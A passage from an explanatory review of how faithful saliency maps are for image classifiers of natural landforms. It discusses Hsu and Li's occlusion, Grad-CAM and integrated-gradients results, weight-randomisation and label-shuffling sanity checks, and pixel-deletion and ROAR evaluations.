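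The last image shows a white iceberg tongue in a white glacier region. Integrated gradients marked the tongue and many other places, and Hsu and Li say that the method responds to shades that may be scattered at random over the image. The black reference could add to the scatter, since it gives more weight to bright pixels and a white scene is bright almost everywhere. Marking the rest of the glacier may not be a mistake, because under the definition that Hsu and Li quote, the tongue is still connected to a glacier, which makes the glacier part of the evidence for the label.

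### The repeat on GeoNat

Hsu and Li repeated the study on GeoNat v1.0, a second dataset of natural features, to check whether the results would hold on other images. In *GeoNat v1.0*, Arundel, Li and Wang (2020) present the dataset as training data for feature mapping. They identify scale and geographical representativeness as major challenges in making such data. Hsu and Li used 540 images from five of its ten classes: bay, bend, crater, island and lake. The new VGG16 correctly labelled 98.89% of its training images and 82.52% of its test images.

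The maps met the goals about as often as before. For the important region, the figures were 84% of 540 images for occlusion, 60% for Grad-CAM and 89% for integrated gradients. For several objects of the same type, they were 29%, 74% and 81% of 119 images, in the same order. No figure in the table changed by more than five percentage points, and each of the 18 differences could be due to chance in samples of this size.

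The GeoNat results are stronger evidence than a second set of similar numbers might suggest. Hsu and Li developed their goals by looking through the maps of the first dataset, then scored those same maps against the goals, so a method's tendencies could have shaped the goals it was scored against. The goals were already fixed when Hsu and Li turned to GeoNat, and the same tendencies appeared again.

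The 2023 study is still very similar to the first. It uses the same network design and the same three methods. Craters and lakes appear in both datasets, and a bend is much like a meander, so only bays and islands are really new. Wenwen Li also co-wrote both datasets' papers. *GeoNatShapes* (2020), a related set of outlines from the US Geological Survey, credits a team at the survey and Li's team at Arizona State University with drawing the outlines by hand.

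The choice of classes also limits the result. Hsu and Li left out gaps and guts because they are uncommon, and basins, valleys and ridges because they are extremely hard to inspect by eye in optical images alone. In the USGS record, for example, the outline of a valley called Bachelor Canyon relies on an old topographic map and elevation data as well as aerial imagery. Nobody could say with confidence from the aerial image alone which pixels a saliency map should highlight. Dropping such classes is sensible if people are to score the maps by eye. But the percentages then cover only features that people can already see, and a geographer would learn more from a faithful saliency map of features that are harder to see, such as ridges.

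Hsu and Li say that two datasets can't establish that their findings hold universally, and they call for more systematic experiments. Testing more datasets would help show how widely the findings hold, but not whether the maps are faithful to the model, because the judge would still be comparing maps with landforms.

### One comparison with two unknowns

Hsu and Li want to learn which methods produce good maps and whether the network has learned concepts that a person would recognise. To answer both questions, they compare the highlighted area with the landform. But a match can answer either question only if the answer to the other is already known.

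In the dune example, Hsu and Li assume that the network used the dunes, so they conclude that Grad-CAM put its scores in the wrong place. Their design can't rule out that the network used the surrounding ground instead, in which case Grad-CAM was right and the other two maps were wrong. Elsewhere, they write that no method meets a goal every time, partly because the model's perception is inconsistent with human perception. But in their table, they count every mismatch against the method.

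The percentages do show that context can't explain all the mismatches. If all three methods were faithful and explained the same quantity, they would miss the landform on the same images, those where the network used something else, and their percentages would be equal. But integrated gradients highlighted the expected region on 87% of the images and Grad-CAM on 58%, so integrated gradients passed and Grad-CAM failed on at least 29% of the images, or about 240. On those images, either one of the two maps is wrong or they are right about different things, since one explains the class probability and the other the class score. Grad-CAM is probably wrong in many of these cases because of its averaging error, but that is a judgement from the formulas, and the counts can't distinguish the two possibilities.

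Another problem with the shape goal is that a score of 79% isn't obviously better than 44%. Li, Hsu and Hu (2025, first published in 2021) note in *Tobler's First Law in GeoAI* that a classifier's highest score often falls on the most distinctive part of an object instead of the whole object. If a network recognises craters by one bright arc of the rim, a faithful map will mark the arc and fail the goal. A map that follows the whole outline will pass, even if the outline appears only because integrated gradients gives more weight to bright pixels.

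*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) also judges the reliability of saliency maps by how they look. It examines location encoders, which turn a pair of coordinates into a list of numbers describing the place. Its saliency maps for satellite images tend to highlight rivers and the edges of water in rainforest, and roads and waterways in cities. Maps of the Atacama and African deserts are much harder to interpret, and the paper takes this as a sign that saliency maps are less reliable over uniform land cover. That may be right, but a faithful map would also have no pattern to interpret if the model recognised deserts by their overall colour, because every part of the image would then matter about equally.

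Some controls could narrow the possibilities. Hsu and Li knew of at least one, since they mention that gradient-based methods can give the same map for an untrained network as for a trained one. However, they report no maps from a randomised network, no random maps, and no pixel-removal scores.

### How far to trust the percentages

The published paper and its appendix do not report who judged the maps, how many judges there were or how often they agreed. Whether a map counts as "clear" or "accurate" depends heavily on the judge. If a stricter judge rejected one in five of the integrated-gradients maps that passed the test for the important region, the pass rate would fall from 87% to about 70%. Hiding the names of the methods would not have helped much, because judges could easily tell a blurred Grad-CAM map from a speckled integrated-gradients map.

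Sampling uncertainty is largest for the goal of marking several objects, which could be tested on only 73 images. Occlusion succeeded on about 22 of them (95% interval roughly 21% to 41%), Grad-CAM on 52 (60% to 80%) and integrated gradients on 58 (69% to 87%). Occlusion clearly did worse than the other two, but the six-image gap between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM is too small to rank one above the other. For the goals that cover all 826 images, the intervals extend only two to three percentage points either side. None of these intervals account for mistakes by the judges.

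Even at 71%, Grad-CAM missed at least one object in each of about 21 images. This is compatible with a 2021 report, cited in the review *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023), that Grad-CAM methods may fail to locate several target objects in a remote-sensing image. To address the problem, the 2021 team built a new network, ECR-CAM, with an added module that reconstructs the input image from the network's features. This encourages the features to keep information about every object. ECR-CAM's maps show more objects, but that doesn't prove the original network's maps were unfaithful, because the new network may use more of the objects than the original did.

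It is also uncertain which images the counts cover. Hsu and Li write that they used the entire training set, which would be about 578 images, or 70% of the dataset, but the table has all 826. They probably scored everything. If so, about seven in ten of the maps explain decisions on images that the network had trained on, where it could have relied on memorised details that don't help with other images. Separate percentages for the test images would better show how the network handles a new landform. The network also mislabelled about 31 of the 826 images. For each of these, Hsu and Li could have mapped either the true class or the class that the network chose, and the two maps can differ, but the paper doesn't specify which one the judges scored.

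The dataset's bounding boxes could have reduced the dependence on judges, because anyone can recompute the overlap between a map and a box. The same laboratory had already used boxes to score detectors. Li and colleagues trained a detector on class labels and object counts, without boxes, then compared its predicted boxes with reference boxes withheld from training. One of their tests used craters, hills, volcanoes and dunes, with about 120 training images per class. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the features with fewer false detections. Their detector averaged 0.80 over the four classes, with 0.88 for craters and 0.73 for dunes.

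They also tested three older detectors, and all four did best on craters and worst on dunes. Saliency maps could behave differently from detection scores, but the gap is still a reason to break down Hsu and Li's percentages by class. A figure pooled over eight classes could hide poor maps of dunes if the maps of craters were good.

Boxes also have errors. Li and colleagues' detector found small craters missing from the database their labels came from, and a score based on those labels would count those detections as mistakes. Even with perfect boxes, the score would measure only plausibility, though more consistently than an unnamed judge does.

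### Using several methods together

No method did well on all six goals, so Hsu and Li recommend applying several at once to cross-validate the results and remove uncertainty, by which they mean map features that come from the method rather than from anything the network learned. This advice is useful but has limits. The occlusion map of the volcanoes, taken alone, suggests that the network used only one of them. The other two maps cast doubt on this, and saturation is a possible explanation, which can be tested by hiding two volcanoes at once. A second map is also enough to cast doubt on the circle that Grad-CAM shows for the oval crater.

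In both cases the disagreement was useful because a known fault in one of the methods explained it. Without such an explanation, disagreement shows only that the maps can't all be right about the same question. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistake.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often six explanation methods agree. The six included integrated gradients but not occlusion or Grad-CAM. For images, they used 1,449 everyday photographs and a pretrained network, and measured agreement by rank correlation. This is 1 when two methods rank the parts of an image in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both hide different combinations of image segments and fit a simple model to the results,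 had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

The two pairs of methods aren't fully comparable, because the first ranked whole segments and the second ranked single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail may affect how much methods disagree. Their results on a table of data about criminal defendants avoid this problem, because every method scored the same seven facts about each person. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. Among these four, the methods with similar formulas agreed, since the first group outputs gradients and the second multiplies them by the size of the input or its distance from a reference.

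Something similar may have happened in the dune example, where occlusion and integrated gradients formed a two-to-one majority against Grad-CAM. In Hsu and Li's setup, both majority methods compare the image with black, occlusion through a black patch and integrated gradients through a black reference image, and both explain the class probability. Grad-CAM makes no comparison with black and explains the class score.

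A small calculation shows how this could mislead. Suppose a network's dune score is 5 times the brightness of the dune minus 5 times the brightness of the ground beside it. If the dune has a brightness of 0.9 and the ground 0.1, the score is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. The network relies equally on both, since either darkening the dune to match the ground or brightening the ground to match the dune would bring the score to 0.

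Blacking out the dune lowers the score by 4.5 and blacking out the ground raises it by 0.5, so an occlusion map of the score gives the dune 4.5 and the ground −0.5. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives the same values. Mapping the probability instead would change their sizes but not their signs. A reader who saw the two methods agree would conclude that the network recognises the dune and that the ground counts slightly against the label. With white in place of black, however, both methods would give −0.5 to the dune and 4.5 to the ground. A reader could discover this dependence on colour by changing the colour in either method, but not by comparing the two methods with the same colour.

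*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a network's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. A network trained this way may be simpler and easier to explain, but agreement between its explanations is weak evidence that they are faithful, because the training rewards agreement directly.

To judge whether cross-checking works on natural features, readers would need to know how often the three methods succeed or fail together, but Hsu and Li give only separate totals. For the important region, the totals of 81%, 58% and 87% mean that all three maps could have passed together on anywhere from 26% to 58% of the images. The totals also don't show how often two methods failed in the same way, which is when cross-checking would mislead most. Hsu and Li's paper has 50 citations in Scopus, an index of academic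 literature. Its data and code are public, so other researchers could redraw the maps and count how often the methods succeed or fail together.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, produced by different methods from the table of defendants, and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how recent it was (33%). A better fit with the person's intuition, which is again plausibility, was nearly as common (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven chose by a personal rule of thumb, five had no clear way to choose, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

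## Evidence from randomised models and shuffled labels

Researchers can test a saliency method without judging its maps by eye. They draw a map for the trained network, then draw it again for a copy with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels. If the two maps match, the first is no evidence of what the network learned, even if it fits the crater closely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed both tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

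### The two tests

The weight test starts with the network's top layer, which produces the class scores. The software replaces that layer's weights with random numbers, redraws the map for the same image and compares it with the original. It then randomises the next layer down as well, redraws the map, and continues until no learned weights remain. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which helps to show which layers the map depends on.

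For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They then trained new networks on these images until each got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared the saliency maps from these networks with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

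They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, randomising its weights in 17 steps. They ran both tests on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one with only dense layers, trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

Four measures recorded how similar two maps were. Two of them are forms of rank correlation, the measure that Krishna and colleagues used. The signed form separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. The unsigned form uses only the size of each attribution, so +0.5 and −0.5 count as equal. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares matching patches of the two maps. For patches $A$ and $B$ it is

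$$\frac{c_1 + 2m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2 + 2v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance, $v_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The last measure counts the edge directions in each block of a map and correlates the counts for the two maps.

The team compared real maps of 50 photographs with random maps to find out what unrelated maps would score. The average scores were within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

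### Which methods passed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as random values replaced the network's learned weights, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, however the team changed the weights. Guided backpropagation is a version of the plain gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For a network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights.

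Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient both gave mixed results. A bird in one photograph was still recognisable on the map after several steps of randomisation, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and edge measure stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Signed and absolute-value maps respond differently to randomised weights because integrated gradients, with a black reference, multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness. Randomisation scrambles the gradients, including their signs, but doesn't change the brightness. A bright pixel on a crater rim might go from +0.45 to −0.40, and a dark pixel beside it from +0.03 to −0.05. Both signs have flipped, but a map of absolute values still shows a strong rim next to weak ground.

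The label test gave similar results. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Integrated gradients maps changed mostly in sign, and the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were at the top of the range, along with those of the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that the team computed SSIM on windows 5 pixels wide, and a Grad-CAM map, which is stretched from a coarse grid, is nearly flat at that scale. The variances and the covariance are then close to zero, the second fraction is close to 1, and SSIM mostly compares average levels. A Grad-CAM map could therefore change a lot and still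 get a high score. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for passing, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on which measure a reader trusts.

### Why an untrained network can outline a crater

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of three photographs and found that it strikingly resembled some of them, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A crater rim is a ring of sharp changes in brightness, so an edge detector would trace it well. Someone who scored maps by how closely they followed the crater's shape might therefore give the top score to an image that has nothing to do with the classifier.

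To explain the resemblance, the team analysed a network with one filter, a ReLU and a final sum. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the filter's nearby outputs are positive. Uniform ground has the same pattern of positive outputs everywhere, so its gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the gradient.

A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the ground has a brightness of 0.2, one rim pixel has a brightness of 0.9, and an untrained filter has the weights 0.5, −0.9 and 0.3. The filter's output is slightly negative on uniform ground, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The output is positive only when the filter is centred one pixel to the left or right of the rim. The gradients for the five pixels centred on the rim are 0.5, −0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and 0.3, and zero everywhere else. The map therefore marks the rim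 even though the network has learned nothing about craters.

Flipping the sign of all three weights makes the filter respond to a bright pixel between darker ones instead of a dark pixel between brighter ones. The gradients become 0.6, −0.8, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.4 around the rim and 0.1 elsewhere, which is the first map plus 0.1 at every pixel. With the colours stretched to the range of each map, the two pictures would be identical, even though the networks respond to opposite patterns. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, and plain gradients passed their weight test on Inception v3.

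### What a failure or a pass proves

If a map stays the same when every weight is random, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. It would look the same whether the network had learned to use the rim, the shadow or the colour of the surrounding plain. A map that fails this test can't be used as evidence that the red pixels are important. They may still be important, because the map could mark the right place by luck.

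Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the network's weights in some way. A faithful map must do so, but an unfaithful map can too. A program that drew a new random map for each network would pass with a nearly perfect score, as the comparison with random maps shows. Adebayo's team reported that Grad-CAM passes, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave positive scores to a strip of the image that their network could not use.

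Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, but researchers sometimes conclude more. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, an image classifier, and finds that its maps change a great deal when the weights are random. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

### Signs, black pixels and brightness

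The result for integrated gradients drew the most specific objections. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team had reported that random and trained networks produced similar maps. In *A Note About* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly argued in reply that the similarity came from dropping the signs of the attributions and including black pixels in the analysis.

About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black reference, those pixels get zero attribution in any network, like the black lake water described earlier, so two maps of the same digit share hundreds of zeros. These shared zeros raise the unsigned rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly showed this with lists of random positive numbers, where the correlation was above 0.8 when only half the positions were zero in both lists.

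They then repeated the weight test on 50 digits. With the black pixels left out, the unsigned correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised, and stayed there. It stayed above zero because both maps still contained the brightness of the same image. Multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424, about the same as for the real maps. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

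The same problem could arise with a satellite image that is half black water. The unsigned correlation would be high because of the water, whatever the network had learned about the shore.

Sundararajan and Taly also object to how the maps are displayed. They recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, and in their examples, parts of a figure 8 then flip from positive to negative as the weights become random. The total of the attributions also approaches zero as the network loses its training, but the map looks just as strong because it is stretched to the full colour range. They do not claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy, and they accept that more work is needed on how people read such maps.

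In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of brightness directly. They drew integrated-gradients maps of photographs in the usual way and again without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which left only the average gradient. The maps without the factor looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the usual maps kept the outline of the subject and had an SSIM about twice as high. For a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, both versions changed as soon as the team randomised the first layer.

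They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. This takes little effort and would be useful for landforms, but the map without the factor loses completeness, meaning that its values no longer divide up the network's output, so it is not simply a corrected version. The experiment shows that an outline in an ordinary integrated-gradients map can come from the image alone. Hsu and Li's integrated-gradients maps scored 79% for following an object's shape, and some of that score might therefore remain even if their network's weights were random.

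### Images with only one thing to highlight

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the model but argue that the original test images could not show whether it did. An MNIST image contains a digit on a black background. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because the image contains nothing else. Faithful maps of the two networks could therefore look alike, so their similarity would not show that the method is flawed.

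To test this, they designed tasks that require a trained network to use something more specific. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to classify digits as complete or incomplete. On complete digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

In another task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits. One network learned to identify the digit and a second learned to identify the added shape, if any, each with 99% accuracy on test images. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

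They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In their example, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for one pretrained on ImageNet that had not yet learned the new task. Plain gradients behaved the same way, so both methods passed.

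These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The evidence consists largely of example maps and covers just two methods, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim. The experiments don't make the guided backpropagation maps in the original study more informative, however. If a map of an isolated digit looks the same with and without training, a reader can't learn anything about the training from it.

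An isolated crater in the middle of an image is much like an MNIST digit. A method could fail the weight test on such images but pass on images that contain both a crater and a lake, where the network must ignore one of them. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate the existing methods, since both methods they tested passed.

### Why noisy maps score well

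Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* with two tests that ranked saliency methods differently. They used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the weight test, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients. They then replaced the patches that each map scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. In this test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the other two methods, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each unit.

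They give two main reasons for the conflict, and the first is noise. If two maps have no covariance, the second fraction in the SSIM formula shrinks to

$$\frac{c_2}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

which is close to zero when the maps vary much from pixel to pixel. Low similarity counts as a good result, so random noise gets an almost ideal score. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary between neighbouring pixels almost as noise does. A speckled gradient map can therefore outscore a smooth one even if both depend equally on the weights.

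The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues saw this in a pretrained VGG16 when they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still showed a lake surface and grass as unimportant.

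They also prove that strong responses in the lower layers tend to dominate the next layer even when its weights are random. If two groups of responses are equally large but one is at least five times as strong, the chance that the weak group's total matches or exceeds a positive total from the strong group is at most about 6% by their formula. A crater rim that produces the strongest responses in the last intact layer will therefore probably still look important after all the layers above it are randomised.

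Some network designs add to the effect, such as the ResNet, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer of a ResNet, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores and the LRP map hardly changed. This was the correct result, because the network was still processing the image in nearly the same way.

When a method fails the test with only the top layers randomised, its map may therefore still be faithful, because the network may still respond to the same places. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a method's maps but can't rank the methods that pass. They concede that their blurring test is imperfect too, because it gives the network unnatural images and its result depends on how the patches are altered.

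### Revised versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before the comparison, which removes much of the speckle. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so the learned lower layers can't preserve the pattern. Removing the speckle made plain gradients and SmoothGrad look worse, as Binder's team would predict, and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16, so noise explains some, but not most, of the original differences.

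The second version doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates the entropy, $\xi$, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map for the random network. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered.

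This prevents a method from scoring well merely because its maps are noisy, since the noise is already in the original. But the entropy does not depend on where the values are. Moving all the high scores from a dune to the gravel would leave it unchanged, so a method that always highlights the wrong part of the image could get the same score as one that highlights the right part.

The new scores changed the ranking of the methods considerably. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every network and dataset. Random maps usually scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly lower than the random maps.

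Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give similar scores after a trivial change to the image or network and different scores after a disruptive one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, all three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74. In each of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, at least one revised version beat the original, though sometimes by as little as 0.001. On VGG16, the biggest improvement was about 0.05.

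In their experiments, every method's maps changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so they count all the methods as passing the yes-or-no test, including guided backpropagation, which failed in 2018. Binder's team defends this yes-or-no use of the test, but without an agreed threshold for change, two careful teams can reach different answers about the same method.

### Object detectors

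Finding natural features often requires a detector, which names each object and draws a box around it. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. A detector needs several maps per object, because the class and each of the box's four coordinates are separate outputs.

For the weight test, the team used three detectors trained on photographs of common objects: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They combined each detector with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each method, and tested the combinations on 15 images. They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, with a highest possible score of 7. For example, a combination lost a point if its map for the random network looked like the output of an edge detector, and gained one if the texture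 of the map had changed.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The scores vary more between detectors than between methods, so Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Guided backpropagation discards negative values only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method gives the same map as the plain gradient. Its score of 7 on that detector is therefore a score for plain gradients. This doesn't explain why integrated gradients also did better on EfficientDet-D0.

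The paper is inconsistent about which combinations passed. According to one passage, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to the conclusion, SSD's maps are insensitive to random weights and only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. Faster R-CNN's guided backpropagation maps contained a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random. The pattern shifted across the image but still kept SSIM high, so SSIM can also make a map look less sensitive than it is.

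The label test used sonar images of underwater debris. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained one SSD detector on the correct labels and another on random class labels with noise added to the box positions. All the methods passed, but for some objects the maps from the two detectors differed only in strength and texture. The team therefore suggests testing each class separately. That would make sense for landforms, because a compact crater and a wide dune field could easily give different results.

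### Tests on landforms

Nobody appears to have published either test on a network trained to recognise landforms, although Klotz and colleagues computed randomisation scores for maps of land-cover images. The results on photographs and digits still suggest that the outlines in Hsu and Li's integrated-gradients maps may come partly from the image itself. The results are mildly encouraging for Grad-CAM, apart from its high SSIM. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) provides the closest evidence for occlusion. It tested two related methods that hide parts of the image, and their maps became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised.

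Hsu and Li's VGG16 was pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on landforms, so randomising all its weights would erase both stages of training. A map could then change completely just because it depended on filters learned from the photographs. Comparing the network's maps before and after its training on landforms would isolate the effect of the second stage. Yona and Greenfeld made this kind of comparison with a pretrained network in the espresso example, where the map left out the baboon only after further training.

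## Evidence from removing pixels and scoring maps on satellite images

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still give its highest values to pixels the network did not use. Deletion tests check for this directly by replacing the pixels with the highest values, running the network again and recording the output. If the network used those pixels, the output should fall further than it would after replacing the same number of other pixels.

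Klotz and colleagues scored saliency maps for satellite images in ten ways, two of which rely on removing pixels. Every saliency method they tested beat a random map on those two scores. Several of the other eight scores didn't reliably separate real maps from random ones.

### How a deletion test works

The tester chooses a fill value, such as black or the average colour of the training images. The software then ranks the pixels, or larger segments, by their values on the map and replaces them step by step. Let $x$ be the image, $x^{(k)}$ the same image with the $k$ highest-ranked segments replaced, and $f$ the probability of the class. One common score is the average share of the output that remains over $K$ steps:

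$$D = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\frac{f(x^{(k)})}{f(x)}$$

Suppose a network gives a dune image a probability of 0.90. When the software follows one map, three replacements lower the probability to 0.45, 0.18 and 0.09. As shares of the original probability, including the starting value, these are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.45. When it follows another map, the probability after each replacement is 0.90, 0.81 and 0.45, and the average share is 0.85. The first map scores better because a lower average is better.

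This test has many variants. Some remove the lowest-ranked pixels first and look for a slow fall in the network's output. Others start from an empty image and add the highest-ranked pixels back. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for ten scores of this general kind and notes that they often conflict. It also proves that one map would be best on all ten if it fit the network's response to every possible set of removed pixels better than any other map, but such a map is not guaranteed to exist.

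### Why black patches can raise the output

Klotz and colleagues show a satellite image that their network gave a 0.90 probability for farmland. When they blacked out a rectangle that included part of the farmland, the probability rose to 0.99. With most of the image black, it was still 0.38. An occlusion map would give that rectangle a value of −0.09, marking it as evidence against farmland, and a deletion test would penalise a map for ranking it highly.

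The rectangle may have hidden something that counted against farmland. But the training images presumably contained no black rectangles, so training did little to shape the network's response to one. Black is an even stranger fill in other bands. Klotz and colleagues point out that a zero in a thermal image has no physical meaning, and that some near-infrared radiation is always present.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

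### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each saliency method, they replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in every training and test image. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If the method had found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. They tested 18 versions of saliency methods on three sets of photographs: ImageNet, birds and food.

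Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal at every level and on all three datasets. They did no better than a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two of its variants did far better than random removal. One squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

The result was poor partly because the researchers ranked pixels by signed value, which put strong evidence against a class last in the order of removal. When they squared the attributions before ranking, the three basic methods did slightly better than random removal, which is still a weak result for methods with full access to the network.

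Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it means that ROAR measures how much the removed pixels would help a new network. A saliency map is meant to show which pixels the original network used. If a dune classifier uses crests, a faithful map will rank the crests first. Once the crests are removed, the new network can learn from the gravel instead and classify dunes just as accurately, so ROAR would count the faithful map as a failure.

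Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with a toy example that also shows this difference. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they treat as an error of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

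But all 16 features also shared a source of noise. A least-squares model, the kind they fitted, will generally give weight to the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. So the original model probably did use them, and the loss measured by the ordinary test was correct. The retrained model could cancel the noise with the four remaining features, without the others. A landform classifier might similarly use flat ground to correct for haze, even though flat ground doesn't indicate whether the image contains a crater.

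### ROAR favours smooth maps

Two later papers tested Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had not. Both used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, because retraining takes a lot of computation. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods and integrated gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same pattern. When integrated gradients was used to select which pixels to remove, the retrained networks' accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

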